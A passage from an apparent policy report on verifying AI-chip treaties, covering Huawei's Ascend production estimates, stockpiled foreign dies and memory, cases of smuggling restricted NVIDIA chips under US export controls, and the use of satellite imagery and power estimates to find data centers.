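The same factories could thus produce between half a million and 5 million chips a year. Some chips would also be lost in packaging. If 80 percent of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes in one of its calculations, all these numbers would fall by a fifth.

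With yields this uncertain, a state could hide far more chips by underreporting the yield than in the earlier foundry example. If the fab achieved a 50 percent yield on a tenth of its wafers but reported 35 percent, the state could hide about 770,000 chips a year, provided it had memory for them. They would nominally equal nearly 390,000 H100s, more than a secret 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP requires. Inspectors could not dismiss 35 percent as implausible, because yields on a difficult new process can be that low.

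To produce 10,000 H100-equivalents at a 35 percent yield, a state would have to divert about 800 wafers, compared with 210 in the earlier H100 example. Those 800 wafers are still little more than 1 percent of one month's capacity.

One way to hide such a diversion is to take the wafers from phone chips. *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Huawei has shipped over 100 million devices with its own Kirin processors since 2023. At the die size and yield in Epoch AI's phone example, those processors would have taken more than 8,000 wafers a month. Shifting a tenth of these wafers to the Ascend 950 would, each year, produce about 250,000 AI chips and reduce Huawei's phone output by some 3 million. Outsiders might notice the drop in phones, but they could attribute it to weak sales.

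SMIC's slow production would also complicate a first inventory, because inspectors would have to count unfinished wafers as well as the chips in the warehouse. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from the first step on the wafer to the packaged chip, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC. At 6,000 wafers a month, 48,000 would be in production at any time, enough for 1.2 million chips at a 35 percent yield.

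### Whether memory still limits output

The formula gives the number of processors, but most Ascends also need high-bandwidth memory. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and XMC, a smaller Chinese company, have started to produce it.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million memory stacks in 2026. At eight stacks per Ascend 910C, that is enough for 250,000 chips, though they estimated up to 300,000. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million chips with unlimited memory. Epoch AI later made a similar estimate, that Chinese memory would support about 240,000 950DT chips in 2026. It treats forecasts of CXMT's capacity as year-end levels and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. These two timing assumptions cut the estimate by a factor of four.

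Huawei has partly worked around the shortage with the 950PR, which appears to use a slower memory similar to LPDDR, the low-power type common in phones. CXMT already makes LPDDR in large volumes. Epoch AI estimates that the 950PR will account for half of Huawei's chips in 2026. It has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei designed it for the stage of inference when a model processes its input, which depends less on bandwidth. Patel and colleagues considered such memory unsuitable for training the leading language models with current methods or for running them on a large scale.

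The 950PR is a problem for a verifier even if it is a mediocre chip. Counting memory stacks is a useful check on a fab because every diverted processor needs them. Counting the kind of memory used in phones would be a much weaker check, because the market for it is so large that enough memory for a few hundred thousand chips could go unnoticed.

The limit on high-bandwidth memory will also loosen if CXMT carries out its expansion. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to this memory in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Patel and colleagues think CXMT could make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of its total capacity, once it has installed the equipment to stack and connect the memory layers. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 with Chinese memory alone. By then, it expects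 the weaker performance of each chip to limit Huawei increasingly. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei's output reaches 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, although Epoch AI describes this calculation as much rougher.

### Stocks of foreign dies and memory

Huawei can also make more chips in a year than China's factories could supply parts for, because it has stockpiled foreign ones. According to Epoch AI, it bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through an intermediary, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way. Each 910C uses two dies, so this is enough for 1.45 million 910Cs, or over 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up the dies by about mid-2026. If Huawei still had a tenth of them and did not declare them, packaging them with memory would yield about 115,000 H100-equivalents.

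China's stock of foreign high-bandwidth memory grew fastest just before US controls cut off the supply. The United States announced the controls on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China between those dates, and that China obtained 13 million stacks in all.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had 2.8 million stacks of this memory left at the start of 2026, assuming that it got 80 percent of the stacks, or 10.4 million. From late 2024 through 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, which contain 6.1 million stacks. If a fifth of the packages failed, making those chips used up 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate.

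The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. With 90 percent of the stacks, Huawei would have had enough for 410,000 chips, but with 70 percent it would have had enough for only 150,000. Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips because smuggled memory would have left part of the stock unused in 2025. It infers the smuggling from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung products and calls this estimate "highly speculative".

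### The dispute over 2025

In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000" (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025; quoted in Wccftech, *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). Three months later, Patel and colleagues estimated 2025 production at 805,000, including 653,000 of the 910C, and called the lower figure "significantly off the mark". Epoch AI's total for 2025 is similar, at 800,000.

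Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Kessler spoke of capacity, and he may have left out chips with TSMC dies, which Patel and colleagues include. They agree that Huawei's output would have been much lower without those dies. But they also thought that SMIC would soon have more than enough capacity, and that a shortage of memory kept the 2025 total below roughly 1.2 million. The agreement between SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI's study uses SemiAnalysis's data on memory production.

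Taken at face value, the two estimates for 2025 differ by at least 400,000 H100-equivalents. That is several times the largest error a verifier could tolerate when trying to rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000.

By December 2025 the official view seemed very different. A letter to the commerce secretary from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a press report that the White House, when it decided to allow H200 sales to China, had considered estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Each official estimate suited the policy it supported, since a low number suggests that export controls are working and a high one suggests that withholding American chips achieves little. NVIDIA, which would benefit from more sales, told The Wire China that China "has millions of domestic chips". Patel and colleagues use their analysis to argue for tighter controls on memory.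 These interests don't make any of the estimates wrong, but a verifier that relied on published figures would be relying on sources with a stake in export policy.

### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

The forecasts for 2026 also measure different things. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) summarizes a Bloomberg report on Huawei's own plans. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately assumes high output to show that Huawei would still fall behind NVIDIA.

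| Source | Huawei's output in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents | Median estimate from each supply of memory |
| IEEE ComSoc | 600,000 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascends | Huawei's plan, from unnamed sources |
| Patel and colleagues | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs | Chinese high-bandwidth memory only |
| Feith | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | Estimate by the Institute for Progress |
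| Council on Foreign Relations | 2 million chips | High scenario |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in units. Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies would make only 800,000 chips with two dies each, so confusing dies with chips would double the count. The top of the testimony's range, 160,000 B300-equivalents, roughly matches the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate if the chips are compared on 4-bit arithmetic. The B300 is especially fast at this, and Epoch AI rates it at almost seven 950s. The testimony's figures look far below Epoch AI's when converted to H100-equivalents, because the top figure is only 400,000 if a B300 equals about 2.5 H100s, as ChinaTalk says of the similar B200.

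Epoch AI's estimate is the most detailed. It includes 750,000 of the 950PR, 430,000 of the 910C and 320,000 of the 950DT, and the total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report, which Epoch AI cites, that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. The estimate now seems to count the 950DT too early. In October 2026 Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said he expected its mass production at the end of the year or early in 2027, according to World Journal's *華為： AI晶片供需平衡 恐要等到2029年*. If all the 950DTs shipped in 2027 instead, the total for 2026 would fall to about 1.2 million chips, or 720,000 H100-equivalents.

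A count of Huawei's chips would still leave out chips from other Chinese designers. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have supplied about 904,000 H100-equivalents (range 560,000 to 1.1 million), and Huawei accounts for a little over three-quarters of that. Cambricon, which competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers, aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

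Huawei has published more about the speed of its 2027 chips than about how many it will make. It has moved the launch of the Ascend 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, and The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that each new generation should roughly double the computing power of the last. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC's advanced capacity to reach 80,000 wafers a month in 2027. In the Council on Foreign Relations' high scenario, Huawei makes 4 million chips that year. The Institute for Progress forecasts, according to ServerNews, that China will have access to 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, about 65 percent of them from American-designed chips. The remaining 3 million or so would mostly have to come from Chinese-designed chips, including those made in earlier years.

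### What outsiders can see

Equipment sales are an early sign of expansion. The Dutch company Besi, which makes machines for bonding dies together, reports its revenue from China every quarter. Epoch AI notes that China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. But imports give only a rough idea of capacity, because Chinese companies order years' worth of machines before new controls take effect and Huawei has set up a company, SiCarrier, to copy foreign tools. New factory buildings are also visible, but they don't show which chips a fab makes or how many of them work.

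Teardowns, in which engineers take a chip apart, can reveal where its components came from. The research firm TechInsights found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in the Ascend 910C, according to Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips*. This is strong evidence about the stockpiles, but teardowns cover only the few chips that someone has obtained, and a state would be unlikely to sell chips it meant to hide.

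Huawei's announcements provide another rough check on the production estimates. The company has deployed over 1,000 "supernodes", systems that each link many chips, with the 910C, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). Huawei's best-known supernode has 384 chips. If all of them were that size, they would contain about 384,000 chips. This total fits the higher production estimates, but it can't settle the dispute over 2025 because some of the systems went into use in 2026. The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* also notes that Huawei gave neither the number of chips per supernode nor a breakdown of shipments.

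Only inspectors inside the fab could replace these guesses with measurements. Checking wafers, tests and rejects, as at any other fab, would make a false yield hard to maintain. Inspectors could tell from the masks that print the pattern which wafers carry Ascend dies and which carry phone chips. They would also need an inventory of the foreign dies and memory that Huawei has stockpiled.

Production from before inspections began would be harder to reconstruct, though foreign companies could still help with the early years. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped about 1.3 million Ascends in 2024 and 2025, nearly all of which depended on foreign memory. If Samsung and the other suppliers shared their sales records, a verifier could set an upper limit on the number of 910Cs that Huawei might have made by then, since 13 million memory stacks are enough for about 1.6 million. Smuggled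 memory would raise that limit somewhat. For chips with memory from CXMT, the verifier would have to rely on Chinese records alone, and the number of these chips grows with every year without inspections.

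## What chip smuggling shows about supply-chain records

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep its most powerful AI chips out of China while letting companies sell them in most other countries. These export controls are the closest existing test of whether anyone can track AI chips after the first sale. The test is imperfect because the rules require licenses and customer checks but no central register of chips. Still, prosecutors, journalists and researchers have spent years looking for smuggled chips, and a verifier could use many of the records they have used.

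### The rules in late 2026

Exporters need a license to ship the most powerful AI chips to China, including NVIDIA's H100 and newer Blackwell chips, and the US Commerce Department denies applications by default. In December 2025 President Trump allowed NVIDIA to sell the H200, which is older than Blackwell, to Chinese companies that pass a security review.

Until recently, a Chinese company could lawfully rent the forbidden chips in a foreign data center. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a license if they know that a data center will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The threshold for a large amount is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote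 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers also need a license to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. American companies in those five countries are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### Contracts and customs records

C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit funded mostly by the US government, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data for restricted NVIDIA chips. In contracts from July 2025 to January 2026, it found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 chips, worth $1.7 million. In trade data from 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. C4ADS published these results in September 2026, eight months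 after the last contracts and about three years after the earliest shipments.

C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that buyers often hid the chips inside large orders for many products, and that the sellers were often regional resellers with no license to sell NVIDIA products. One of its examples, from Shanghai Maritime University, is a tender that had not yet led to a contract, so it shows that the university wanted the chips but not that it received them.

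Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. Military units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025. But the records do not show whether any restricted chips reached the military, as The Wire China notes in *How the PLA has tried to get around chip export controls*.

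Trade data come closer to proving delivery, but they depend on what the shipper wrote on the form. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that some valuable shipments in the C4ADS data had no recorded weight or insurance value. Two Hong Kong companies dominated the imports, and one traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025. The other, ELB International, also appears in All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), an earlier search that found six shipments worth $642,060. The two searches may have found some of the same chips, so their totals can't simply be added.

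### Imports that exceed the chips on site

The largest suspected gap involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records show that it imported at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware containing 136,000 GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. When NVIDIA cataloged the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs. Bloomberg reported the difference of about 50,000 in December 2025, two to three years after the first imports.

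The Megaspeed case compares customs data with an on-site count, as a verifier would do on a larger scale for a whole country. The method worked because more than a third of the chips were missing. A 1 percent gap would have been 1,360 GPUs, which differences in record-keeping might explain.

Even the larger gap does not prove smuggling. A letter from Senator Tom Cotton's office cites a report that American officials found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center, so some of the missing GPUs may have been waiting for installation. The $4.6 billion figure covers everything Megaspeed imported into Southeast Asia, though Tom's Hardware presents it as the value of hardware that went on to China.

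The investigation has been slow. The Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) described it in a joint statement in November 2026, which MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarizes. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 but did not ask NVIDIA for sales records until May 2025. The following month, NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist until November 2026. The order cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the joint statement announced no charges against it, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export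 violations*.

One of Megaspeed's suppliers was Aivres, a Californian company owned by Inspur, a Chinese company. Aivres took its present name after the United States blacklisted companies related to Inspur in March 2023. It exported at least $5.6 billion of chips to two companies in Malaysia, including Megaspeed, between April 2024 and February 2026, according to a CBS News investigation described in Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*. The report came out in November 2026, more than two years after the first of these exports. The chips may have stayed in Malaysia, so the figure doesn't measure smuggling. It also overlaps with Megaspeed's imports.

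### What prosecutors have alleged

Prosecutors can demand private messages and company records. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes cases that relied on such messages. By November 2026, the Justice Department had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations.

In the largest case, prosecutors allege that employees of the American server maker Supermicro sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which sent many of them on to China. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the indictment specifically alleges that $510 million of these servers reached China in April and May 2025. It also says that the front company had no room to store or use most of what it bought. The Commerce Department had stopped shipments to the front company long before the public learned of the case.

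In a smaller case, Hao Global bought 60 circuit boards, each with up to eight H100s, from the computer maker Lenovo in October 2024. The Wire China reports from court documents that Hao Global told Lenovo's compliance staff the chips were for a customer in the United States. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong. The real buyer was in Shenzhen, so Lenovo's sales ledger would have placed the chips in the wrong country from the start. Epoch AI puts Hao Global's total at 1,776 H100s and, citing a plea deal, believes they reached China.

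Inspections after a sale don't always stop diversion. One broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips was so large that NVIDIA sent staff to check the installation, but Epoch AI still lists the chips as diverted.

### Servers as collateral in Shanghai

In November 2026 Bloomberg found restricted chips through loan documents. A company in Shanghai had borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million) with its hardware as collateral, including a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The lender's filing gave the rack's serial number. Reporters looked it up in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the rack, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Gigabyte refused to tell them who had bought it or when.

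The rack weighs about 1.5 tonnes, and NVIDIA's chief executive had claimed that such racks were too big to smuggle. Each chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the rack provides about 180, more than 11 times the draft treaty's limit for an undeclared cluster.

The same data center housed 32 servers with H200 chips, which another company had described in its 2025 loan documents. That company also received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia in May 2025, 18 months before the report. The customs form described the goods as "storage chassis", but the product code was for computing servers. Each unit cost $264,108, so there were about 42 units. If each was a server with eight H100s or H200s, the shipment contained about 330 chips, enough to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days.

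The filings are strong evidence that restricted chips reached Shanghai, because a borrower had little reason to invent hardware that its lender could inspect. But Bloomberg could not establish how the rack entered China, and it has no evidence that Megaspeed sent hardware to the site, although the borrower is one of Megaspeed's service providers. The filings also cover only equipment used to secure loans, so they can't show how many chips the data center has.

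### Approved buyers with empty offices

Buyers can also be hard to identify when the sale is legal. In 2026 the Commerce Department approved a young Chinese company, New Matrix, to assemble H200s into servers. *New York Times* reporters visited its listed address in Beijing that autumn and found an unfinished, empty space. The managers of the industrial park had no record of the company. In September the newspaper had found a deserted office at the address of another approved assembler, Maginfra. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) includes both accounts.

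Company records connect New Matrix's owners to an investment fund on the US blacklist, and analysts think Maginfra is an offshoot of Inspur. Both companies may therefore be fronts, though the newspaper does not claim that either diverted chips. An assembler could also work somewhere other than its registered office. But the visits came months after the approvals and needed no secret information. A treaty's register could have the same weakness if it accepted addresses without checking them.

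### Estimates of the total

The next table compares three estimates of how many chips smugglers have moved into China. The CNAS interval is the one Epoch AI reports.

| Source | Period | Median estimate | 90 percent interval | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 | Number of sellers times chips per seller |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Projects the CNAS estimate into 2025 |
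| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Combines known cases with a market estimate |

Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips amounts to about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the time and roughly a third of China's. Even the low end of its range is close to the 325,000 H100s that could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, though the smuggled chips are probably scattered among many owners.

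For its first calculation, Epoch AI added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Allegations involving Supermicro and Megaspeed make up almost 90 percent of this total. If the Megaspeed chips never left Southeast Asia, the total would fall to 171,000. Epoch AI then lowered its total to account for doubtful allegations and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of 530,000.

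Its second calculation starts from the number of sellers in China, where selling restricted chips is legal. Journalists had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI assumed about 38 to 150 for that year, multiplied that by a wide range of sales per seller, and added chips that buyers might import without a dealer. This gave a median of 700,000.

The calculations roughly agree, which is encouraging, but the three studies are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI took much of its market calculation from CNAS. If journalists misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

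Searches of individual records find only a tiny fraction of these totals. The 50 shipments and the university purchases in the C4ADS study add up to $15.1 million. At the prices in the Supermicro case, even the 290,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's low estimate would be worth about $5 billion, more than 300 times as much. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the problem because it counted only chips named in the available documents. Comparing national totals reveals larger gaps, such as the $3.2 billion difference between Malaysian and Chinese records of server trade, but doesn't identify which shipments were illegal.

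### Why known cases give no detection rate

Studies of smuggling rely mainly on discovered cases, so the true total is uncertain. Epoch AI's list adds up to 282,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming every allegation in it is correct, the total would be about 350,000 if 80 percent of smuggled chips were detected, and 2.8 million if 10 percent were.

Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of 25 percent for chip smuggling, influenced by estimates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, while a footnote gives 10 to 60. Neither range comes from observing how often chip smugglers get caught. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, since large or careless operations are easier to notice than small, careful ones.

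Two independent lists of cases could help estimate the total number of smuggling schemes. Suppose journalists find 40 schemes, prosecutors find 30, and 10 are on both lists. Prosecutors found a quarter of the schemes that journalists found, so if they also found a quarter of all schemes, there would be 120. But prosecutors read the news and journalists read indictments, so the lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate is too low. The overlap can also be hard to measure. Epoch AI can't tell how many of the chips in a *Financial Times* investigation of the Chinese market also belong to the Supermicro case.

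Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. These discoveries help reconstruct the total number of smuggled chips but may come too late for a verifier. Eighteen months passed between the US Commerce Department's request for NVIDIA's records on Megaspeed and the blacklisting, long enough for six consecutive secret training runs of 90 days each.

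### Chips rented abroad

All these totals leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on NVIDIA chips there, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The Institute for Security and Technology called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import chips.

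Rented chips pose a different problem for a verifier. The data center can declare them and they can respond to attestation requests, but the verifier still has to find out who is using them and for what. Counting them as smuggled would overstate the number of hidden chips, but they still add to what China can do.

The new American rule may produce useful records. The Commerce Department expects suppliers to keep evidence of how foreign data centers check their customers' ownership, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has also said that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. But the American rule's limit would be too high for the strictest agreements, since 750 H100s could do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, more than twice what the draft treaty allows.

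### Smugglers and states

Much of this evidence exists because smuggling is a business. Dealers advertise to find customers, and the Shanghai companies named their servers in loan documents because they needed money. A government hiding chips from treaty inspectors would not need to advertise them or borrow against them. It could also keep its contracts out of public databases and order banks and customs officers to stay silent. Success against smugglers is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would catch a government.

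Investigators of chip smuggling have lacked powers that a treaty could give them. Gigabyte could refuse to name the buyer of the Shanghai rack, but a treaty could give inspectors access to its ledgers. Inspectors could also compare NVIDIA's site counts with customs data every few months, instead of waiting for a newspaper to do it. Location checks on the chips might show sooner that some had left the permitted country. China has not promised to enforce American export controls, but under a treaty it would have to account for the chips on its territory.

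Past smuggling would still distort the first inventory. The seller's records place a smuggled chip in Malaysia or the United States, so inspectors would find it missing there, not in China. If smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China and Beijing declared none of them, its declaration could match the official import records exactly. Inspectors would have to start with the shortages in other countries, whose governments may not know where the chips went.

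## Finding data centers by satellite and electricity use

If a verifier's records no longer show where some chips are, it can look for the buildings that house them, because much of the power and cooling equipment is usually outdoors. Researchers can now buy satellite images sharp enough to count the fans on a roof. They have learned a lot from these images about data centers whose owners didn't try to hide them, but finding a site that nobody has mentioned is much harder.

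### What a data center looks like from above

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units sit on the roof or around the building and look like rectangles with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row beside the building. A substation, which connects the site to the grid, looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on it. In China, a building often covers the substation, so only the cables coming out of the building are visible.

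According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst can recognize most of this equipment if each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less on the ground. Recognizing the small fans on air-cooled chillers requires pixels below 30 centimeters. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, hidden from satellites, but their cooling towers are outside.

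Even a large, openly built site can lack the most useful of these features, visible cooling fans. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building. Generators are also a less dependable guide, because the largest AI data centers increasingly have backup power for much less than their peak use.

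### From a news report to a power estimate

Epoch AI usually starts with company announcements, news reports, social media posts and commercial databases, then looks for the data center in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county, found a large area of cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

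*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) also starts with addresses from vendors' records, then uses aerial images to check that each one has a building that could plausibly be a data center. It warns that the images can be out of date and may not show the newest sites.

While searching satellite images of an Ohio business park for part of Meta's Prometheus data center, Epoch AI came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Skilled analysts can evidently spot an unlisted data center within a small area, but searching a whole country is a much bigger job. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so covering China's 9.6 million square kilometers once would cost at least $144 million. A government with its own satellites would not have to buy images, but its analysts would still have to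 examine them.

Once Epoch AI has located a site, it estimates the power from the cooling equipment. Jean-Stanislas Denain, one of its researchers, told 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that cooling is a very useful clue when there is little direct information about power. The calculation is:

power of computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

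The overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates the building's cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, based on the size of the fans. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts of cooling capacity.

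Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Its *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site has 237 megawatts of computing equipment and 199,000 H100-equivalents. If the power estimate alone were off by up to a factor of 1.4, the true number of H100-equivalents could be anywhere between 142,000 and 279,000. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model produced an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 gigawatts.

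The chips are out of sight, so Epoch AI often infers the chip model from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. The chip model matters because some chips do far more work per watt than others. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most electrical power of any known AI data center, at 1,037 megawatts. Yet Epoch AI estimates that it has about a quarter less computing power than Colossus 2 in Memphis, which draws 946 megawatts.

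In the United States, other documents help correct such mistakes. Backup generators and gas turbines need air quality permits, which many local governments publish online. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources, with figures for the power of each building ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. A secret government site would have no public permits, so a verifier would have to rely on the images alone.

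### How much of the world Epoch AI has mapped

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the database in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. They held about 15 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, a figure Koopmanschap and Barten still used in July 2026. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because the world total is an estimate.

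Coverage tripled in a year to 46 percent, but that figure doesn't measure the chance of finding a hidden site, because Epoch AI looks for the largest data centers first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Its database now has 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment, an average of about 157 megawatts each. A site with 10,000 H100s would be about a sixteenth of that size. Epoch AI says that many data centers under 100 megawatts are probably missing and could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

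China is the largest gap for a verifier. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that uses the same data, counted three Chinese sites among the 86 in the database in September. It attributes the low number to the limits of what open sources can verify, and warns against reading it as a sign of where companies are building. The number is low even though Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States.

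One of the Chinese sites is Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In November Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lowered its estimates for the site from 184 to 170 megawatts and from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents. Those 81,000 H100-equivalents are about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, and about 7 percent of the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributed to all Chinese companies at the end of 2025. Most of the Chinese companies' other computing power must be at sites the public database does not yet include, or in other countries.

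### Construction sites and finished buildings

The Federation of American Scientists report examines two data centers in detail. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two projects are not fully independent.

The first case is a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free satellite image from the day before confirms this. In April 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 18 days earlier shows parts of the building without foundations, and the steel frame was still unfinished in August. Satellite images can therefore show when a developer has exaggerated its progress, and could be used in the same way to check whether a state has understated its own.

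The earliest Ajman image is more relevant to finding a secret site. Taken in May 2024, five months before the announcement, it shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units. An analyst who didn't know Khazna's plans would have had no reason to suspect a data center.

The other case is xAI's Colossus, an older neighbor of Colossus 2 in Memphis. The company had applied for permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from a chartered airplane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Analysts also noticed that a new substation was about the size of one rated at 150 megawatts, and the local utility later confirmed it would supply that much. In both cases, the analysts knew what the site was and had official figures to compare with the images.

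The Federation of American Scientists report concludes that ordinary satellite images are "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch". They work best for tracking construction, which changes large areas of land over months. A finished data center changes little from one image to the next, and its main hall may look like any other big building. The report deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and notes that smaller ones can fit inside existing commercial or industrial buildings. If a state moved chips into an old factory, the only construction visible by satellite might be some new cooling units.

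### Heat from space and closer looks

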